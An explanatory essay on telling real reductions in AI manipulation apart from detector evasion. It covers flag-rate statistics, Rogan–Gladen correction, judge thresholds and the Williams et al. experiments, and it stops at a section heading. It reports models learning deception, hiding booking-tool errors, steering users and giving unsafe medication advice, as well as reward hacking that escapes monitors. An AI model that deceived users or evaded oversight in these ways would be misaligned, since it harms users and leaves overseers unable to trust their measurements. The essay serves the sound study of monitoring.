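# When fewer outputs are flagged as manipulative: real reduction or detector evasion under optimisation

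## What a flag rate measures and how training comes to depend on the detector

The flag rate of a language model is the share of its outputs that an automatic detector marks as having some unwanted property. Developers compute it because nobody can read millions of conversations, and they track it across model versions. When the property is manipulation, whether a falling flag rate is good news depends a great deal on whether and how the detector was used in training.

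Suppose a travel company has a booking assistant, a language model that can call a booking tool, and trains it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The tool sometimes fails. Users see only what the assistant tells them, and they rate bad news poorly. A second language model reads the conversations and flags replies as manipulative. It flags 12% of replies at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the assistant partway through training) and 4% at a later one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated version of this set-up, with language models playing the users.

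A lower flag rate may mean that the true rate, the share of outputs that are manipulative whether or not they are flagged, has fallen. Or it may reflect evasion, in which the assistant manipulates about as often as before but in forms that the detector misses. For example, instead of claiming that a failed booking went through, it asks whether the user really wants to travel in such weather. This does not imply that the model planned to evade the detector. Training made some replies more common and others rarer, and the common ones now happen to be ones that the detector doesn't flag. With evasion, the detector's sensitivity, the share of manipulative outputs that it flags, has dropped. Its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged, also matters because false alarms count towards the flag rate.

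More ordinary causes would produce the same fall. The assistant may refuse more requests, or pass more users to a human agent, while behaving as before in the conversations it still handles. Heavy training can also damage a model. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models on programming problems and discarded one run in which the model had collapsed into giving correctly formatted answers that all failed even the visible test. Its rate of successful cheating was zero because none of its answers succeeded.

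The flag rate may have fallen because the mix of tasks changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with real people about public policy. When the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had a covert goal but no such instruction. The same model would therefore show a rate of about 19.6% on a test set split evenly between the two conditions, and 13.1% if only a fifth of the conversations carried the instruction.

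Finally, the detector may have changed, sometimes only slightly, through a new version, a reworded prompt or a different threshold. Zhou and Tao validated one detector on the model's activity at the end of its written code, but during training they read the activity a little later, after a fixed question and answer about truthfulness. The detector's score was at the numerical floor from the first recorded step, even though the model kept cheating.

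### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means influencing a person's beliefs or choices by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, against their interest or without their informed agreement, though the literature has no settled definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed definitions along four axes: whether training gives the system an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent (some process of planning towards the effect), whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether harm results. A definition used for measurement works better without intent, because nobody can yet reliably detect it in a model.

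Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. A detector applied to transcripts measures only the attempts. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much participants changed their minds or behaviour, so even a real fall in attempts is weak evidence that outcome harm has fallen.

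A failed test is easy to label because anyone who runs the program again gets the same result. The assistant's question about the weather is harder, because the same words are good advice if a blizzard is on the way and steering if the booking tool has just returned an error that the reply leaves out. To tell the two apart, a labeller needs the tool's log, some idea of what the user wants, and a guess at what the user would otherwise have done. *Misalignment classifiers* makes the related point that a wrong answer may be a lie or just a mistake.

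Studies of human labelling support this. They usually report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators saw only conversations between AI agents and answered four yes/no questions about each, such as whether an agent had attempted persuasion. Pairs of annotators agreed on 68% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.27. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) studies manipulation by selective disclosure. Two graduate students saw the full evidence behind each label and reached a kappa of 0.78 on 100 samples. The tasks differ too much for the gap to measure the value of context, but the annotators with more context agreed more, as one would expect.

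Labels also become less reliable as manipulation becomes subtler. The five annotators of *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), who reached a kappa of 0.43, found anger and shaming straightforward to label but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. If training pushes a model away from overt manipulation, it pushes the model towards the forms on which people agree least. Flag rates are then harder to interpret, because developers use human labels both to train detectors and to check them.

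### Detectors, rewards and written reasoning

There are three main types of detector. A judge model is a general language model instructed to grade outputs. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score outputs for manipulation. A probe computes a score from the activations of the model that wrote the output, which are the internal numbers that model computes while producing the text. Often the probe is just a weighted sum of them. For each type, the developer picks a threshold and flags outputs that score above it.

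Their accuracy depends heavily on which cases they are tested on. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by university experts, but its accuracy fell to 57.3% on a challenge set of borderline replies, measured against two human raters. The challenge set had no obviously innocent replies, so it understates everyday accuracy, but it is a better guide to how the judge would do on a model that no longer manipulates blatantly. In *CogManip* (2026), judge and human scores for 1,680 dialogues correlated at 0.459 after standardisation, so they share about a fifth of their variance.

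The training discussed here is mostly reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a numerical score called the reward, and an update makes high-reward replies more probable. In the booking case the reward is the user's rating. More often it comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the task's author did not intend, such as hard-coding the answers to visible tests. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, normally the one it started as.

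Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A detector can check this text as well as the answer, and the text sometimes makes explicit what the answer conceals. But a model can continue reward hacking after its chain of thought stops showing it, which is called obfuscated reward hacking.

### How training comes to depend on the detector

The most direct way to make training depend on the detector is to put its score into the reward. If $r$ is the user's rating and $s$ the suspicion score, the company trains on $r - \alpha s$, where $\alpha$ sets how heavily suspicion is penalised. The assistant can raise this quantity by manipulating less or by manipulating in ways that score low, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Such a detector is in the loop, meaning that its verdicts affect what training rewards, keeps or selects.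 This arrangement is common. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the leading methods for making models well-behaved already rely on a human or AI judge's opinion of whether an output looks good.

A detector can also filter the training data. Say the company discards every flagged conversation and trains the assistant on the well-rated ones that remain. The assistant is never penalised for a flag, but it can still learn the kinds of manipulation that the judge misses. If 100 well-rated conversations are manipulative and the judge flags 80, the only manipulative conversations the assistant learns to imitate are the 20 that the judge missed.

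Then there is selection. A developer who compares several checkpoints, or tries many wordings of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), and keeps the one with the fewest flags has optimised against the detector without training on it. How much this matters is disputed. Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines that 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend), that 90% of aligned models pass a test and that 90% of misaligned ones fail it. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes gets an aligned one with probability

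$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

If the developer instead trains on the test, and small adjustments are enough to pass it, MacDermott guesses that the figure stays near 10%. The 50% holds only for blind resampling. He concedes that real developers let earlier scores guide what they try next. The more they do so, the closer they come to training on the test, and searching through two hundred rewrites of a prompt comes closer than choosing among five checkpoints. In both cases, the chosen version's flag rate is poor evidence of how manipulative it is, because it was chosen for having a low flag rate.

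The last route needs no contact between the detector and training. If the reward model and the detector were built from the same base model or trained on the same data, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Training makes a reply more common when the reward model wrongly scores it highly, and the detector will probably misjudge that reply too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judge models favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

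Extra judges help less than independent ones would, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, the ten are equivalent to $10/2.89$, or about 3.5, independent judges. They also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. None of these studies looked at manipulation specifically. Human labellers agree poorly on what counts as manipulation, so there is little reason to expect judges' errors to be more independent there.

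Any of these dependencies can arise by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses an example in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error had gone unnoticed through two earlier models. A developer's belief that a detector stayed out of training therefore needs checking.

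A held-out detector is one that had no influence on training, filtering, prompt design or the choice of checkpoint. Complete separation is probably unattainable because, as *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* observes, very few things have exactly zero correlation with alignment, and ordinary training objectives already contain many partial proxies for it. One alternative to relying on detectors is an unflagged audit, in which people review a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed.

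### Measuring the pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards higher reward. Within a single run, the number of training steps will do as a measure. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ candidate replies and a scorer keeps the best, it is $n$. A measure that covers both is the KL distance between the optimised model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

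$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

For a prompt $x$, this distance averages over the new model's replies $y$ how much likelier each has become, on a logarithmic scale. A reply whose probability has risen from 0.2% to 20% counts as $\log 100$, about 4.6, in that average. For best-of-$n$, the distance depends only on $n$, provided no two candidates tie. The winner's rank $u$ among all possible replies, scaled to run from 0 to 1, has density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The distance is 1.8 for sixteen candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand.

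Under Goodhart's law, optimising for a measure weakens its link to what it stood for. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which treated one reward model's scores as the truth ("gold") and used other models trained on its labels as proxies. As the KL distance $K$ grew, the gold score at first rose roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, then fell, although the optimisation still targeted a higher proxy score.

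Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the useful amount of pressure to the information in the proxy. In their simplified model the gold rewards of possible replies are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, the proxy rests on $M$ pairwise comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given prompt. The gain in gold reward is then at most

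$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that threshold by only about 0.7. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model scored general quality to provide the gold reward, so the formula does not set a safe limit for a manipulation detector. The general reasoning still applies, because a detector trained on finitely many labels can guide only a limited amount of optimisation.

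KL distance is still an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning took a larger KL distance than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold score and to degrade it, so equal distances under the two methods do not mean equal pressure. KL distance also counts every change in the model. A booking assistant that has learned to answer in Portuguese has moved far from its starting point, but that change may have nothing to do with the judge.

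## Why the flag rate alone cannot tell the two readings apart

Flags come from manipulative outputs that the detector catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Write $\theta$ for the true rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ for sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ for specificity. A share $\theta$ of outputs is manipulative, and the detector flags a fraction $\mathrm{Se}$ of those. The remaining share, $1-\theta$, is harmless, and the detector flags a fraction $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ of that. The flag rate $f$ is the sum:

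$$f = \theta\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{Sp}).$$

The developer observes only $f$, and one equation is not enough to determine the three unknowns on the right. Somebody has to label outputs by hand to measure them.

Take the booking assistant again, with figures that are purely an illustration. At an early checkpoint it manipulates in 20% of its replies. The judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies, so it flags 17.6% of all replies. After more training it flags 5.9%. Two accounts of the later checkpoint fit that number exactly, with specificity at 98% throughout:

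| | True rate | Sensitivity | Manipulation caught | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 16.0% | 1.6% | 17.6% |
| After, real reduction | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| After, evasion | 20% | 21.5% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 5.9% |

With specificity fixed at 98%, any other combination of true rate and sensitivity that satisfies $\theta(\mathrm{Se}-0.02)=0.039$ also gives a flag rate of 5.9%. The true rate would be 4% if the judge now caught all manipulation, and 40%, twice the starting level, if it caught only 11.75%.

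The two cases differ in the replies that the judge passed, of which about 1% are manipulative after a real reduction and about 17% under evasion. Reading the flagged replies hardly helps to tell the cases apart, because the share that are correctly flagged is 68% after a real reduction and 73% under evasion, by the standard formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. Collecting more conversations does not help either, because a larger sample only measures the 5.9% flag rate more precisely.

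### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed solving the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{f + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

At the early checkpoint, the correction gives the right answer, $0.156/0.78 = 20\%$. At the later checkpoint, using the old sensitivity gives $0.039/0.78 = 5\%$ whether the assistant manipulates less or only evades the detector, because the inputs are the same in both cases. If it is evading the detector, using the true sensitivity at that checkpoint gives $0.039/0.195 = 20\%$. The correction therefore works only if someone measures sensitivity again at each level of optimisation, on outputs from that checkpoint.

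The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is the detector's chance of flagging a manipulative output minus its chance of flagging a harmless one. If $J$ is zero, the flag rate carries no information about the true rate. If $J$ is between zero and one, the flag rate changes less than the true rate does, so the 15-point fall in manipulation in the table lowers the flag rate by only 11.7 points. In the evasion case, $J$ drops from 0.78 to 0.195, so the same change in manipulation would move the flag rate only a quarter as much.

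*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how imprecise a corrected rate can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. A developer tracking a flag rate of a few per cent has a similar problem, because false alarms can make up much of a rate that low. Measuring the detector's errors well takes a good number of labelled harmless replies as well as manipulative ones.

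The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge in the example flagged fewer than 2% of replies, the estimate would be negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that this means the observed rate could not have arisen from the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Sampling error can cause this when the rate is near the limit, but so can validation data that no longer apply. The formula also gives no useful estimate once a detector flags nothing.

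Developers can also reverse the calculation to set a pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true and false positive rates on a small labelled set, then converts a limit on the real failure rate into a limit on how many outputs the judge may flag. In the booking example, a developer who will accept manipulation in at most 5% of replies would set the flag-rate limit at $0.02 + 0.78 \times 0.05 = 5.9\%$. The assistant that still manipulates in a fifth of its replies would have a flag rate exactly at this limit.

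### What the corrections assume

Researchers have recently adapted these methods for models used as judges. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combine the Rogan–Gladen estimate with an interval that reflects both the outputs being scored and the smaller, human-labelled calibration set. They show that the estimate remains unbiased even when the calibration set and the outputs under test have different distributions.

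That guarantee covers only a change in the true rate between the two sets. The judge's chance of flagging an output, given whether the output really is manipulative, must stay the same. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. Under evasion, sensitivity falls even though the judge and prompt are the same, because the manipulative outputs are of a different kind. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, states the same condition for the correction as "constant test characteristics".

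An alternative called prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. A human labels a random sample of the outputs, and the developer corrects the overall flag rate by the difference between the judge's rate and the human's on that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. The proof assumes that chance alone decides which outputs get a human label, so the labelled outputs must come from the same model as the rest.

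The booking example shows what happens if they do not. At the early checkpoint the judge flagged 17.6% when the true rate was 20%, so the adjustment is +2.4 points. Adding it to the later checkpoint's flag rate of 5.9% gives 8.3%, which is wrong under both evasion and a real reduction. Fresh labels on a large random sample from the later checkpoint would fix the problem. Under evasion, they would show that the judge now undercounts by 14.1 points, and adding those to 5.9% gives the correct 20%.

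### Calibrating once for two models

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to calibrate the judge on one model and apply the result to the next. Doing so makes the specificity terms cancel when the developer subtracts one corrected rate from the other, which leaves

$$\hat\theta_{\text{after}} - \hat\theta_{\text{before}} = \frac{f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}}}{J}.$$

A shared calibration can therefore only enlarge the change in the flag rate, not reverse or eliminate it. In the booking example, it turns a fall of 11.7 points into a fall of 15, whether the assistant has become less manipulative or has learned to evade the detector.

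Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting error. If the sensitivity for the new model differs from the calibrated value by $\Delta\mathrm{Se}$, and the specificity by $\Delta\mathrm{Sp}$, the corrected rate for the new model is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta\mathrm{Se} - (1-\theta)\,\Delta\mathrm{Sp}}{J},$$

where $J$ is the value from the old calibration. For the evasion case this is $0.2 \times (-0.585)/0.78 = -15$ points, precisely the distance from the true 20% to the estimated 5%. The division by $J$ means that a weak detector magnifies any mismatch.

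Fiedler then tested the practice on real data where the truth was available. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and judge models assessed their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's calibration moved the estimate further from the truth, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval (49.3 to 19.4 points behind) that excluded the true difference.

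Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check easily catches the biology case, but it is not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind when the two models were practically tied. These models came from different companies, and two checkpoints of one model might be more alike. But training that rewards whatever the judge misses would make the checkpoints differ in how often the judge misses manipulative outputs.

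### Calibrating each model separately

Calibrating separately for each model removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise. Each corrected rate has its own uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, and these uncertainties add up when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. In Fiedler's biology case, giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction produced an estimate close to zero, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Prediction-powered inference did better, recovering the right direction, but it overstated Gemma's lead at about 14 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

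Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found the same difficulty when comparing prompts. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer, built from rules plus a judge model for ambiguous cases, flagged answers that made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. The scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught. But the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. With 48 answers per prompt, this variation was not statistically significant.

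One comparison was between a neutral request to reconsider and a prompt that confidently insisted the invented thing existed. The scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 points higher under the confident prompt. Crayton corrected the rate in each condition using sensitivity and specificity estimated from 48 answers in that condition. This reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to establish the direction of the difference. Labelling the same 300 cases directly under both prompts gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, so the 7.0 is itself uncertain. Even so, matched labels on the cases of interest gave an estimate precise enough to use, which the correction from a small separate sample did not.

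The choice of cases for the calibration set also matters. On a sample that Crayton deliberately weighted toward hard cases, the same scorer's F1 was 0.669. Such a set is useful for finding failures, but its error rates do not describe typical outputs, so they should not go into the formula.

A developer could tell the two accounts in the table apart using twenty replies from the later checkpoint that people had confirmed as manipulative. The judge would flag about sixteen of them if its sensitivity were unchanged and about four under evasion. Finding the twenty is harder, because the search has to include replies that the judge passed. Drawing only from flagged replies would make the measured sensitivity 100% by construction. At a true rate of 5%, people would have to read around 400 randomly chosen replies to find twenty manipulative ones.

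Someone who has read 400 random replies can either count the manipulative ones directly or use those labels to correct the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods, assuming that the judge can score an unlimited number of outputs. By their variance formula, correcting the early booking judge gives an estimate with about half the variance of a plain human count from the same number of labels. Under evasion, when the judge's sensitivity is 21.5%, the corrected estimate has about eight times the variance of the plain count, even if the judge's errors have been measured correctly. Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary judges on real data. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, none of seven judge models was accurate enough to beat the plain count, though one was on an easier benchmark.

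A judge's accuracy can be measured throughout training when the correct answers are known. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. They also logged the answer key, but it did not affect the reward. On 25,600 answers that the model wrote during training, the judge's probabilities stayed fairly close to the real success rates, and the gap did not grow over the 100 training steps. Training against a judge therefore does not always make it less accurate. But when they trained only on problems that the model had mostly failed at the start, the same judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. Both researchers work for the company that built the judge, and 100 steps is a short run. Manipulation has no answer key, so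 the equivalent check on a detector would need human labels from every checkpoint.

### When the detector's threshold moves

In the examples so far, the outputs changed while the detector stayed the same. A flag rate can also fall because the detector's threshold for flagging has risen, even if its ability to distinguish manipulative outputs from harmless ones has not declined. Signal detection theory separates this ability from the threshold. In its standard model, the suspicion scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of manipulative outputs follow the same curve shifted right by a distance $d'$. The detector flags every output that scores above the threshold $t$.

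The distance $d'$ measures discrimination, that is, how well the scores separate the two groups. The criterion, $c = t - d'/2$, measures how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the curves. If $z$ converts a proportion into the matching position on the standard bell curve, both follow from the two rates that a labelled sample provides:

$$d' = z(\mathrm{Se}) - z(1-\mathrm{Sp}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\mathrm{Se}) + z(1-\mathrm{Sp})\right].$$

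The early booking judge, with its 80% sensitivity and 2% false alarms, has a $d'$ of 2.90 and a threshold of 2.05. Suppose that only the threshold changes, rising to 3.44. The assistant's true rate of manipulation is still 20%, and the judge still ranks replies as well as before, but sensitivity drops to 29%, false alarms fall to 0.03%, and the flag rate is again 5.9%.

Under evasion, the threshold stays at 2.05, but the average score of manipulative replies falls from 2.90 to about 1.27. The detector now discriminates less well, although nobody has changed it. A developer can tell evasion from a threshold change by rerunning the detector on stored replies from the early checkpoint. The flag rate on those replies will have dropped if the threshold has moved, but not if only the assistant has changed.

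Thresholds can shift unintentionally. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three open-weight models to check worked solutions to mathematics problems. In one condition, the context already contained an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then carried out a repair request. The control context instead contained an exchange of similar length unrelated to checking. The solution being tested and the judging instructions were byte-for-byte identical in both conditions.

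With the earlier check and repair in context, the models raised fewer false alarms on solutions that people had verified as correct. The false-alarm rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three models and five instruction wordings. To find out whether the models had become better checkers or merely more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also gave them solutions with known errors. Compared with having no earlier exchange in context, the criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but no change in discrimination ($d'$) did. The test was only half as sensitive to changes in $d'$ as to changes in the criterion, and most of the estimates leaned slightly towards better discrimination, so a small improvement remains possible.

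In this case leniency did no harm overall. Under the main wording, detection of real errors fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points, less than false alarms did. When one of the researchers read 50 of one model's original false alarms, 41 were plainly wrong. The finding is limited to mathematics, however, and two other models failed an initial screening for whether instructions changed their false-alarm rate. For one of them, the rate moved slightly in the opposite direction.

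The cause of the shift was ordinary and could affect flag rates too. A company might keep the same judge and judging prompt but have the judge rewrite the manipulative replies it finds, leaving earlier rewrites in its context. The company would then report an unchanged detector, even though the detector's threshold could have moved. Shifts of the size that Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured could not explain a drop from 17.6% to 5.9% if the judge makes few false alarms, but they could matter a good deal if it flags many harmless replies. One of the three models in their study wrongly flagged 69% of correct solutions to begin with.

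### A filter that works once

Filtering the training data can produce a real reduction and a blind spot at the same time. This can be shown with a toy model, whose numbers are again invented for illustration. Suppose that every reply the booking assistant can write belongs to a fixed kind, which the judge either always flags or never flags. At the start, 16% of replies are manipulative and of a kind the judge catches, 4% are manipulative and of a kind it misses, and 80% are harmless. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies.

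As in the earlier filtering example, the company trains the assistant only on what the judge passes. That leaves the 4% of missed manipulation and 78.4% of harmless replies, so the share of manipulation is now

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.784} \approx 4.9\%.$$

This is a real fall from 20%, and users are better off for it. But all the remaining manipulation is of a kind the judge never flags, so the judge's sensitivity on the new assistant is zero.

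Suppose the company then continues training on user ratings. In each round it trains the assistant to imitate the replies that users liked, with the judge still filtering. If users like 60% of the missed manipulative replies and 40% of the harmless ones, each round multiplies the odds of manipulation (its share divided by the share of harmless replies) by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The odds start at $0.04/0.784 = 0.051$. After four rounds manipulation is back above its original 20%, and after six the odds are $0.051 \times 1.5^6 = 0.58$, or a share of about 37%, even though the judge has flagged nothing since the first pass.

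The model is greatly simplified. Real assistants do not imitate their training data exactly, and they can produce kinds of reply that were absent at the start. Training away one form of manipulation may also weaken related forms that the judge misses, which would push the factor below 1 and let the real reduction continue. At a factor of exactly 1, the share would stay at 4.9% indefinitely. The judge's flag rate is zero in every case, and which case occurs depends on what users reward and on how training on some replies generalises to others.

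## Experiments that train on user feedback and filter with a judge

The booking assistant comes from an experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated user ratings, with and without a judge filtering the training data. The experiment is the most direct test of whether a filter reduces manipulation or changes its form. The work dates from November 2024, which is old for this field, and appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had only eight billion parameters.

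### How the training worked

In each round of training, the current model holds a batch of conversations, and a second language model, playing the user, rates the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth become bad ones, which gives ten of each from the usual batch of 160 conversations per environment. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then makes the good replies more probable and the bad ones less so. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs only a label for each reply, whereas many other methods need a comparison between two replies to the same message.

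The rounds continue until the ratings stop rising. The researchers then evaluate the highest-rated checkpoint, which is the one a company would probably release. A simpler method that only imitates the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the manipulation to the feedback rather than to KTO.

They built four environments, each with its own way for a user to reward bad behaviour:

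| Environment | Situation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Approval | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | No mention of the error | To claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
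| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | The user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these environments, so the model never trained on the same one twice and had to learn general strategies. Before training, Llama behaved well almost everywhere, with exceptions in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training rounds and grew more extreme. In one published example, an organ-transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the trained model replies that one missed dose probably won't make a huge difference.

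A model trained only on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings when the researchers tested it in the booking environment. Rewarding one form of manipulation can therefore produce another that nobody rewarded, which is relevant to how filtering might generalise.

### What the veto changed

In the filtered runs, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and could veto them before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions. In the basic one, they asked the judge whether the assistant's replies were harmful. In the second, they gave it a long list of principles, including a rule against deceptive and manipulative conduct. In the third, they asked it for a harm score from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In the fourth, they used the basic question but added the vetoed conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them, so training pushed the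 model away from whatever the judge flagged.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. The advantages of the finer scale and the negative examples were not additive. In the booking environment, the veto stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the change with a user who wants a weekend pass to a film festival and wonders whether the subtitles will be tiring. When the lookup fails, the original Llama mentions a technical issue and offers to try again. After training on ratings alone, the model invents dates and a price of $50. After training with the veto, it doesn't mention the failed lookup, but agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass.

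Without any filter, the model had already learned steering as one of three ways of hiding errors, and the veto removed a competing one. This is probably some improvement for users, since a person who has been talked out of going to a festival is better off than one who turns up wrongly believing they have a ticket. But a detector that checked only for false claims of success would have shown the problem as almost eliminated.

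The environment's design may have encouraged the steering. The template for failed tool calls asked for a closing instruction not to suggest buying or booking after an error, so an assistant that discouraged the booking was partly obeying that instruction, even though it concealed the reason. Many of the simulated users also voiced a doubt in their first message, such as a worry about monkeys in Bali, which the assistant could use to discourage them. A different error message or a more decided customer might have led to a different kind of evasion, or to less evasion.

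The judge could see the tool calls, and its prompt for the booking environment explicitly listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues had expected the veto to work there as long as the judge could see the tool's output, and were surprised when it did not.

### Two ways for a filter to fail

The researchers then examined the conversations that had passed the veto and found that the problems differed by environment. In booking-assistance and action-advice, problematic behaviour was still common. The judge did not detect the subtler forms, so the model kept learning from them.

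The judge filtered much more effectively in therapy-talk and political-questions, where the conversations that passed were far less problematic than the model's average output. Even so, the model could learn to produce harmful replies consistently after training only on borderline conversations that the judge had rated harmless. Rewarding mild encouragement apparently taught it to be encouraging in general.

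These failures affect the flag rate differently. It can fall while manipulation continues if the judge misses the manipulation, but it stays up if the model goes beyond its filtered training data, because the judge still catches the result. In most of the environments, the judge was still vetoing a large fraction of conversations during training, whereas in the toy model of filtering, one pass removed every kind of reply that the judge could recognise. Filtering training data does not reliably stop a model from producing what the filter rejects, so a high veto rate during training is a useful warning.

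### How independent the measurement was

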